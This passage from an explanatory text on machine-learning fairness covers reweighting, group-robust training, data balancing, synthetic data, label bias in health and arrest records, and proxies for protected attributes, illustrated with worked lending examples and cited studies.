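A weight of 25 on 20 people gives unstable results. Say the model's true error rate is 10% in both groups. We would expect two errors among the 20 people from group B, but about one sample in eight would contain none by chance, and about one in eight would contain four or more. Even if group A's measured rate is exactly 10%, the weighted error would be 5% with no errors in group B and 15% with four. A common summary of this instability is

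effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which here is 1,000² / (20 × 25² + 980 × 0.51²), or about 78. The weighted average over 1,000 people is as unstable as a plain average over 78. Training has the same problem, since the model adapts to the peculiarities of those 20 borrowers. This may be one reason why weighting helped less than a better allocation in the experiments of Rolf and colleagues.

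Weighting may have no effect on a very flexible model. A large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss on each example ends up close to zero whatever its weight. Weighting therefore needs regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training data perfectly, for example by stopping training early or penalising large parameter values.

### Training for the worst group

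Importance weights depend on how many people a group has, which is only a rough guide to how badly the model treats it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group-robust training, looks at the losses themselves. It chooses the model with the smallest value of

max(average loss in group 1, …, average loss in group m)

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical algorithm that gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses during training, and adjusts the model according to the current weights. In a simplified example, two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8. One update with a step size of 1 multiplies their weights by e^0.2 and e^0.8, then rescales them to about 0.35 and 0.65.

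One of their tests trained a model to recognise blond hair using CelebA, a dataset with 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. They defined four groups by sex and hair colour, the smallest of which was blond men, with 1,387 photographs. A network with standard training classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly, but only 41.1% in the worst group. Group-robust training also scored 41.1% in that group, because the network had fitted all the training photographs and no group had any loss left to reduce. When the researchers stopped training early, the group-robust model's worst-group accuracy rose to 88.3%.

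Sagawa and colleagues then tuned each method separately. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 47.8% with standard training, 83.3% with fixed weights based on group size and 88.9% with group-robust training. Both remedies lowered average accuracy by two points. On MultiNLI, a language task, fixed weights did slightly worse than standard training, while group-robust training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. They also proved that for some models, including neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that produce the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

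Group-robust training can cause levelling down when one group's outcomes are noisier, because the algorithm keeps shifting weight to that group even if no model could predict its outcomes better.

### Balancing groups within each outcome

CelebA's training set has many photographs of both men (68,261) and women (94,509), but 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men. A model can therefore use "looks like a man" as a shortcut for predicting "not blond". Including equal numbers of men and women would leave this shortcut intact. To remove it, a developer has to balance men and women within each outcome, blond and not blond.

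A bank might have records of 800 borrowers from group A, 60% of whom repaid, and 200 from group B, 30% of whom repaid. If it drops 600 of group A's records at random, the groups are the same size, but the repayment rates are still about 60% and 30%. Group membership, or any proxy for it, predicts repayment as well as before.

The bank could instead cut all four combinations of group and outcome to the size of the smallest, the 60 people in group B who repaid. Half of each group would then have repaid, but only 240 of the 1,000 records would remain. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, describe a weight that achieves the same independence while keeping every record:

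weight = (share with the outcome × share in the group) / share with both

For group B's good borrowers, this is 0.54 × 0.20 / 0.06 = 1.8. The table shows the number of records in each combination, multiplied by its weight.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 480 × 0.90 = 432 | 60 × 1.80 = 108 |
| Defaulted | 320 × 1.15 = 368 | 140 × 0.657 = 92 |
| Repayment rate before weighting | 60% | 30% |
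| Repayment rate after weighting | 54% | 54% |

After weighting, knowing someone's group no longer helps to predict repayment, so proxies for group are less useful to the model. Weighting has the same goal as an invariance objective but works by adjusting the data. The drawback is that the model learns from repayment rates that don't match the records. With no other information about an applicant, it would predict a 54% chance of repayment in either group.

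### Simple balancing against complex methods

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether such simple methods can match complex ones. Besides CelebA and MultiNLI, they used Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, and CivilComments, where toxic comments mention identities such as religion more often than other comments. They ran each method with 50 combinations of settings, five times each. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by both attribute and outcome.

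| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice (repeats examples that a first model got wrong) | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Balancing outcomes only, by sampling rare ones more often | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Balancing groups, by sampling small ones more often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
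| Balancing groups, by dropping examples | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group-robust training | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Dropping examples performed as well as group-robust training on three of the four datasets, within the variation between runs, and took about a seventh of the computing time. On CelebA, it used 5,548 of the 162,770 photographs.

The exception is MultiNLI, where group-robust training did better. The model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is that sentences with words like "never" are often contradictions. Only 7% of the examples contain such words, so the shortcut is of limited use and the model has to learn much more than that. Dropping examples until the groups are equal leaves it about 4% of the data to learn from. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group-robust training did better because it can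 correct a mild shortcut without losing so much data.

Standard training did much better on CelebA here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the researchers tuned more settings. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer with a small budget for recording protected attributes should therefore probably spend it on the validation data first.

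Dropping examples also depended much less on regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points when examples were dropped and by 12 when small groups were sampled more often. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation that applies to classifiers that draw their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Only the most extreme examples determine that boundary. If extreme values are fairly common, a large group has more of them than a small one, and they push the boundary towards the small group. Repeating the small group's examples doesn't make them more extreme, but dropping some of the large group's examples balances the extremes of the two groups.

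### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network turns the representation into a prediction. In last-layer retraining, a developer trains the whole network as usual, then keeps the representation fixed and trains a new last layer on held-out data. This takes little compute and needs group labels only for the held-out data. It can work only if the network has already learned the useful features but relies too much on the shortcut.

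Earlier researchers had found that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when those data were as unbalanced as the original training set, and called this a "free lunch". Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain it in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements didn't support their first hypothesis, which was that the network squeezes the representations of its training examples together in a way that favours large groups, and that fresh data corrects this.

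They then varied the ratio of small to large group sizes from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out data were better balanced than the original training set. The earlier gains, which had seemed free, therefore came partly from better-balanced data. In one earlier experiment, for example, the held-out data came from a validation set that was already better balanced than the training set.

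The choice of balancing method mattered because methods that are equivalent in theory behave differently during training. Sampling a small group more often and giving it a larger weight are equivalent on average, and both made worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments as training went on, while dropping examples did not. Hill and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way a whole network changes during training, and retraining the last layer with balanced outcomes recovered most of the lost accuracy. Dropping examples to balance only the outcomes made results worse on Waterbirds, because it removed many examples from groups that were already tiny.

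### When balancing leaves a link or creates one

Schrouff and colleagues examined whether balancing groups within each outcome prevents a model from using an unwanted attribute. They altered images of handwritten digits and the text of Amazon reviews so that they knew exactly how each unwanted attribute was related to the right answer. After training models on balanced data, they tested them on data in which the attribute and the answer were unrelated. They also tried training on the balanced data with an added invariance objective.

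| Task and unwanted cue | Worst-group accuracy after balancing | Effect of adding an invariance objective |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, with a coloured strip that tends to go with the answer | 83.6% | Little change |
| Digits, with a strip and also a cross that tends to go with both the strip and the answer | 55.5% | Worse |
| Digits, with a strip whose colour depends on the attribute and the answer together | 0.0% | Much better |
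| Helpfulness of reviews, with altered spellings that tend to go with the rating | 39.9% | Worse at medium strength |

Balancing worked well in the first case, where worst-group accuracy without it was 38.0%. In the second, the researchers balanced the strip but not the cross, so the model could still use the cross. In the third, the colour is still informative about the answer after balancing.

The reviews are the least obvious case, and a lending example with the same causal structure shows what happens. Suppose debt and the local economy both affect repayment, and half of each group has low debt. The groups tend to live in different towns, and jobs are scarce where group B tends to live. Group membership also affects first names, which have no effect on repayment. In group A, 90% of borrowers with low debt repay and 50% of those with high debt do. In group B, the figures are 50% and 10%.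 Overall, 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay.

Now the bank weights its records so that half of each group has repaid. In group A, it gives more weight to defaulters, most of whom have high debt. In group B, it gives more weight to people who repaid, most of whom have low debt. As a result, people with low debt make up about 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Balancing has removed the link between group and repayment but created a new one between group and debt.

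In the original records, an invariance objective that makes scores independent of group would not discourage the model from using debt, because debt is unrelated to group there. In the balanced records, the objective penalises the model for using debt, which is the input the bank wants it to use. In the review experiment, applying the objective to the original data made accuracy nearly constant across test sets. On balanced data, a medium-strength objective made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was also lower overall. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the invariance objective without balancing for this structure.

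A developer rarely knows the causal structure. In experiments with CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. After testing several explanations, the researchers suspected that another attribute, perhaps an unrecorded one, was linked to hair colour.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found a similar problem in models that recognise objects or activities in photographs. They balanced the training data so that each label appeared about equally often with men and with women, then trained a second model to guess the person's sex from either the correct labels or the first model's predictions. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

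| Dataset and training data | Sex guessed from correct labels | Sex guessed from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects), original | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| imSitu (activities), original | 68.3% | 76.9% |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% |

Balancing removed most of the information about sex from the labels but much less from the predictions. After adjusting for the models' mistakes, the researchers found that the predictions revealed about as much extra information about sex as before. They suggest that the models used unlabelled things in the pictures. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, for example, a model may associate children with cooking and then predict cooking more often for women, because children appear with women more often. COCO labels only 80 types of object, so no one could balance everything else. Wang and colleagues had more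 success with adversarial training, which penalises a representation that reveals sex.

### Generating artificial examples

Repeating a record adds no variety, but a generative model can produce new examples that resemble the real ones. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on medical images. They generated equal numbers of images for each group, kept the frequency of each disease unchanged, and trained diagnostic models on a mix of real and generated images.

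For chest X-rays from a different source than the training data, the average AUC rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. The researchers also trained skin-disease models with at most 100 real images from the under-represented sex. On Australian patients, adding generated images raised detection of high-risk conditions by 63.5% and made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller. Repeating the rarer images narrowed the gap only slightly.

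*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) points out that, in addition to the 100 images, the skin-image generator had learned from unlabelled images, including some from the places where the researchers tested the models. Much of the benefit may have come from those real images. The X-ray result is better evidence for generation itself, because that generator had no images from the outside source. In an earlier version of the work, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023) reported that dermatologists found only half of the generated skin images good enough to diagnose.

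Newer experiments suggest that generated images work best alongside plenty of real ones. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports adding 40,000 balanced generated images to different amounts of real data. The score was the correlation between predictions and true diagnoses, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With 40,000 real images, adding the generated ones raised the score for the worst-performing group from 0.17 to 0.31, compared with 0.20 for a balanced selection of real images alone. With only 500 real images, adding the generated ones made results worse, because there was too little real data to offset the ways they differed from real images.

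In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), training first on artificial X-rays and then on real ones worked better than mixing them. According to *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026), having an equal number of examples from every group is not necessarily best. Its theory also accounts for the bias that unrealistic examples introduce.

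*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) notes that repeating or weighting examples cannot help a group that is absent from the data, and tests whether a generator can fill the gap by combining what it has learned about other groups. This could work if, say, the effects of age and sex on an X-ray simply add up. But if a disease looks different in older women for some other reason, the generator cannot learn this from data on other groups. *SynthFaces* (2026), a balanced dataset of artificial faces, made several systems treat groups more equally, but its creators warn that rare combinations may come out less realistic or less varied.

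Ktena and colleagues add that a generator may produce images that don't show the requested disease, so a diagnostic model trained on them would make confident mistakes. They recommend testing on real patients and continuing to collect real data. A generator also learns from the labels in its training data, so if doctors have often missed a disease in one group, some of the "healthy" images it produces for that group will show the disease.

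## Records that misstate the outcome

Collecting, weighting and generating examples all change whose records a model learns from, but they don't change the recorded outcomes. A recorded outcome is often a stand-in for something harder to observe. For example, a bank uses records of missed payments to judge who is a reliable borrower. If the stand-in is wrong in different ways for different groups, the dataset has label bias, and a model will learn that error even from a sample with the right share of every group.

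### Constructs and measurements

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow the distinction between constructs and measurements from the social sciences. A construct is something one wants to know but cannot observe directly, such as how effective a teacher is. A measurement is something observable that represents it, such as the change in pupils' test scores. Every measurement relies on assumptions about how the two are related, and Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in research on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between them. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of an employer who measures employees' quality by their past salaries, and so reinforces existing pay gaps between sexes and races.

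Even records of height can be wrong. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would remove the random errors, but the averages would still exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

One way to test a measurement is to compare it with something that should be related to the construct but was not used in the measurement. Comparing it with another measurement of the same construct is riskier, because both may share a flaw. For example, the COMPAS score counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If it agreed with another score based on arrests, that would be little evidence that either predicts crime.

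### Health costs in place of health needs

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American hospitals. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that helps choose patients for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients scoring in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

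The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the threshold for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

The cause was the label the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of costs understated their needs. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers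 suggest other reasons for the lower costs, such as transport, competing demands from work, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. First, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair was equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no real model would have when making its prediction. Second, they trained three new models that differed only in the label they predicted.

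| What the model predicted | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement had made a much smaller difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

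The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using a new label that combined health with costs, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Counting diagnoses is a better label, but it may also understate Black patients' needs, because people who visit doctors less receive fewer diagnoses. The programme is also meant for the patients who would benefit most from it, and the hospitals assume that these are the sickest.

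### Arrests in place of crimes

Courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, but they want to know whether the defendant will commit another crime. Many researchers have regarded arrests for violent crime as a fairly unbiased measure of offending, because the police have less discretion over them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues checked this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender, in 16 US states. The table shows how often these incidents led to an arrest.

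| Crime | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Suppose that 100 White and 100 Black defendants each commit another robbery. At these rates, the records would show 36 White reoffenders and 19 Black reoffenders, and a model trained on them would estimate that the White defendants were nearly twice as likely to reoffend.

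For drug crimes, the evidence suggests an error in the opposite direction. Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed records of drug crime in Oakland, California, into an algorithm published by PredPol, which sold crime-prediction software. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, the algorithm would have sent police to places where they would target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar across races. This was a simulation and did not examine predictions that any police force had used (The Markup, 2021).

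No single correction would fit even the violent crimes. Much of the gap arises because police make fewer arrests in places where more of the offenders are Black. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black, while in and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims and that communities that distrust the police may cooperate less. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the mix of cases. The records also omit unreported crimes, so researchers can't use them to measure the full error.

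### Why more of the same records do not help

In the earlier lending example, a strict branch's records put group B's repayment rate at 30% instead of the true 45%. An estimate of the group's repayment rate from n of these records has a random error that shrinks as n grows, and a fixed error of 15 percentage points. Together they give

typical error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / n + 0.15²)

With correct labels, the fixed part disappears and the typical error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / n).

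| Records of group B | 95% range around the recorded rate of 30% | Typical error, strict branch | Typical error, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% to 50% | 18.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 100 | 21% to 39% | 15.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 10,000 | 29% to 31% | 15.0 points | 0.5 points |

With 20 records, the bank is still uncertain enough to allow for the true rate of 45%, but with 10,000 it can be almost sure of a wrong rate. Twenty correctly labelled records would give a better estimate than any number of records from the strict branch.

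Errors that affect everyone alike do less damage. If a clerk mistakenly reversed one outcome in ten at random, an applicant's recorded chance of repaying would be 0.1 + 0.8 × the true chance. This would leave applicants in the same order and only add noise to the labels.

### An experiment with known errors

Researchers usually test remedies for bias on datasets whose errors nobody knows. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, instead started with student records in which men and women passed at similar rates, and assumed that these were fair and correct. They used a Portuguese school dataset of 649 pupils, a version of it with perfectly equal pass rates, and two online courses with over 7,000 students each. They then damaged the training data in one way at a time, at increasing intensity, always to the disadvantage of boys or men:

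- Label bias: they lowered the group's scores before applying the pass mark, so some students who had passed became failures.
- Random selection: they deleted members of the group at random.
- Self-selection: they deleted members of the group, mostly those with low scores, as if only the strongest had applied.
- Malicious selection: they deleted men who had passed and women who had failed.

Label bias did much more harm than the other biases. Random selection had almost no effect beyond making the dataset smaller, which fits the results of Ceccon and colleagues. The other two kinds of selection mattered little in the large datasets, except at extreme levels or when the researchers removed the most informative inputs.

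Legast and colleagues then tried eight remedies and judged them against the original, undamaged labels. Reweighing uses the weights described earlier, which make outcome and group independent. Massaging changes borderline training labels until both groups have the same rate of favourable outcomes. The last five methods in the table adjust a trained model's decisions, and three of them change only its lowest-confidence decisions.

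| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Helped | Nearly restored fair results | Nearly restored fair results |
| Massaging | Helped | Created new unfairness | Created new unfairness |
| Leaving out sex | Helped | Nearly restored fair results | Nearly restored fair results |
| Adjusting for equalised odds | No help or harm | No help or harm | No help or harm |
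| Adjusting for calibrated equalised odds | No help or harm | Created new unfairness | Created new unfairness |
| Changing uncertain decisions for demographic parity | Nearly restored fair results | Created new unfairness | Created new unfairness |
| Changing uncertain decisions for equal opportunity | Mixed | Mixed | Created new unfairness |
| Changing uncertain decisions for average odds | Mixed | Mixed | No help or harm |

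Whether massaging helps depends on the type of error in the data. It can correct some wrong labels, but when the labels are right and the sample is distorted, it replaces correct labels with wrong ones.

The remedies ranked differently when the researchers tested them on damaged labels, as a developer normally has to. In one of the online courses, changing uncertain decisions to achieve parity was one of the two best remedies for label bias when tested on the original labels, but it looked poor on the damaged ones. Massaging, leaving out sex and adjusting for equalised odds all looked good on the damaged labels, even though they lost a lot of accuracy on the original ones.

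In the lending example, a perfect model approves all 45 good borrowers in group B. But 15 of those approvals are mistakes according to the strict branch's records, so the model's measured false positive rate is 15/70, or 21%, compared with zero in group A. A model that copies the branch gets a perfect score against those records. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't use the recorded outcomes, though a distorted test sample can still skew it.

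Parity did well partly because of the study design. Men and women passed at nearly equal rates in the original data, so equalising the rates moves predictions towards the correct outcomes. Leaving sex out of the inputs worked for a similar reason, and Legast and colleagues expect it to work less well where other inputs are more closely correlated with sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a lending simulation in which enforcing parity removed every gap between groups, and attributes this to the simulated error, which shifted the labels by a constant amount. Constraints that relied on the biased labels failed whatever form the error took.

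### Repairing the labels

The simplest fix is to choose a better target, as in the hospital case. This works only if someone has already recorded a closer measure of the construct and the developer knows the field well enough to recognise it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that they didn't need a new statistical technique to remove race from the predictions.

If no better measure exists, independent reviewers can relabel some cases. The bank could ask people who don't know an applicant's group or branch to apply one definition of default to a random sample of payment histories. This works only if the underlying evidence survives and is reliable. Relabeling can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, and no one can relabel a crime that went unreported. The sample doesn't need to be large enough to train a model. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler,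 Nyarko and Goel, 2023) suggests using a small set of true labels to choose between models trained on the biased ones.

A developer can also write down a model of the labelling error and work backwards. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets developers express their assumptions as a short program, for example that labels are correct for one group and sometimes too unfavourable for the other. For the strict branch, this assumption gives

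true repayment rate = recorded rate / (1 − share of good borrowers recorded as defaulters)

If the branch misrecords a third of good borrowers, the true rate is 0.30 / 0.667 = 45%. If it misrecords a fifth, the true rate is 37.5%, and if it misrecords half, 60%. The records are equally consistent with all three, so the misrecording rate has to come from another source. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible assumptions to see whether the decision changes.

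Some methods look for wrong labels without correct ones to compare them with. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that flags places where the labels on an image disagree with a model's confident predictions. But to reduce the disparities that wrong labels cause, the method requires knowing which group has the cleaner labels.

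### Choosing inputs when the labels stay wrong

A developer who has to keep a biased label can still limit what the model learns from it. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since each was more likely to lead to an arrest. But a model trained to predict arrests will give the person in the heavily policed area the higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested again. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, leaving out the neighbourhood improves predictions of the true outcome. The result holds when, among people who are alike in the other inputs, the neighbourhood is related to arrests in one direction and to crime in the other. Checking the direction for crime requires knowledge or assumptions that arrest records can't supply.

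They also used a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released. A model trained to predict costs from current health alone found more high-need patients, and selected more Black patients, than one that also used past costs and demographic data. This held for every programme size they tested.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tried a similar approach on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated admissions officers' scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by up to 2.5 points on average, on a scale from 4 to 20. They trained one model on general-purpose numerical summaries of the application documents, which preserved almost all the information about gender. At the highest level of bias, almost no women ranked in this model's top fifth of applicants. A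 second model used 396 facts and ratings that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades and work experience. At every level of bias, it selected more women than the first model did, and the applicants it selected were better qualified.

This protection did not hold when the researchers instead biased the scores in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom were men. The quality of the selected applicants fell as the bias grew, because an applicant's subject was one of the 396 inputs.

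## Removing the protected attribute from the inputs

The protected attribute is the most obvious input to leave out of a model. For example, a lender might delete the race column from its records and otherwise train as usual. This approach is called fairness through unawareness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call it anti-classification, a term from legal scholarship, and define it as the requirement that two people who match on every other input receive the same decision.

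Removing the protected attribute fits an ordinary idea of equal treatment, and a model with no column for sex can't learn to subtract points for being a woman. Anyone can check that a lender has removed the attribute by reading the list of inputs. The lender doesn't have to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, or ask its customers about their religion. Legast and colleagues found that removing the attribute can also reduce the effect of label bias.

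### How a postcode stands in for a group

Suppose a bank has approved 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B. The groups are the same size and live in two postcodes, with 80% of group A in the first and 80% of group B in the second. The bank trains a model to predict its past decisions and gives it only the postcode as input.

In group A's postcode, the past approval rate was 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. In group B's, it was 36%. The model predicts these rates for everyone who lives there, so the average prediction is 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 36% = 50.4% for group A and 39.6% for group B. The predictions are 10.8 points apart, although the model has never seen anyone's group. In general, for two groups of equal size,

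gap in predictions = original gap × (share in own postcode − share in the other)²

which here is 30 × 0.6² = 10.8.

Most datasets contain more than one proxy. Suppose the bank adds others, such as the applicant's school or mobile phone network. Assume that all the proxies are equally informative and that they are independent within each group, so knowing one does not help predict another.

| Number of proxies | Gap in average predictions |
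|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 points |
| 2 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 24.3 |
| 10 | 28.5 |

With ten proxies, the gap is almost back to the original 30 points. Real proxies overlap, so it would grow more slowly as proxies are added, but real datasets may have hundreds of inputs.

Turning predictions into decisions can widen the gap further. If the bank approves everyone whose predicted chance is at least one half, the postcode model approves everyone in the first postcode and nobody in the second. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a gap twice as large as in the bank's past decisions.

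A lender can also discriminate on purpose without using the protected attribute. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their incomes and credit histories, much like the illegal practice of redlining. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas.

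Deleting proxies such as the postcode as well requires deciding what counts as a proxy. This is difficult because almost every input is slightly related to race or sex, and many also have legitimate uses. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) offers a formal definition of proxy use and algorithms that detect it and remove it from a trained model. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapt the idea to models that add up weighted inputs. They look for a component of the model that is closely correlated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. A component can combine several inputs, such as a person's degree subject, past employers and part-time work, which may together reveal their sex even if none of them does so alone. Names and other hints in a CV can also reveal a person's sex.

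When the law bans the use of a trait that helps predict the outcome, a model trained for accuracy will tend to rely on substitutes for it, whether or not anybody intended this. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) expect this problem to grow as models and datasets get larger.

### Race in medical images

A developer can at least go through the columns of a table, but an image has no columns and can contain information about a protected attribute that nobody knows how to see. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race using X-rays and scans from several hospitals, a task radiologists generally regard as impossible. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients.

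| What the model used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a source it had not trained on | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |

The last three rows show tests of obvious explanations, none of which comes close to accounting for the results. When the researchers filtered the images to leave only fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were X-rays, but the model still recognised race. It usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole, and it did better than chance even with images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. No region of the body consistently accounted for the predictions.

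Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it could be impossible to make a medical imaging model "colorblind" by removing the features that encode race. Their evidence is strong, but it concerns what a model can learn when trained to recognise race. It does not establish that a model trained to find pneumonia uses race, or that any such use causes its errors.

The explanation is also less settled than the table suggests. When the researchers trained a model on X-rays with the same mix of diseases in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the diagnoses alone imply. In a similar study of heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex accurately, but their predictions of race were less accurate, carried over poorly between hospitals, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that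 differ between racial groups. Whether a model detects race itself or characteristics that go with it makes little difference to a developer who hopes that deleting race from the inputs will be enough. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### When a blind model misjudges a group

Proxies make deleting the protected attribute ineffective, and deletion can also cause harm when the same input predicts different outcomes in different groups. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit another violent crime, so a score that ignores sex can overstate a woman's risk and lead a judge to treat her too harshly. Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions have adopted separate tools for men and women for this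 reason.

Suppose that 50% of men and 30% of women with a certain criminal record reoffend, and that men make up 80% of the defendants with that record. A model given the record but not the defendant's sex predicts 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46% for all of them, which is 4 points too low for men and 16 points too high for women. The error is larger for women because the prediction is an average weighted by group size, and there are fewer women. Training on equal numbers of men and women would change the prediction to 40%, which is 10 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women.

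How often real tools make this mistake is less clear. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites one finding that COMPAS places too many women in its high-risk categories and another that its scores are calibrated for gender. The argument also depends on the labels being accurate. If the police are less likely to arrest a woman than a man for the same offence, part of the recorded difference is label bias, and a tool that uses sex will reproduce it.

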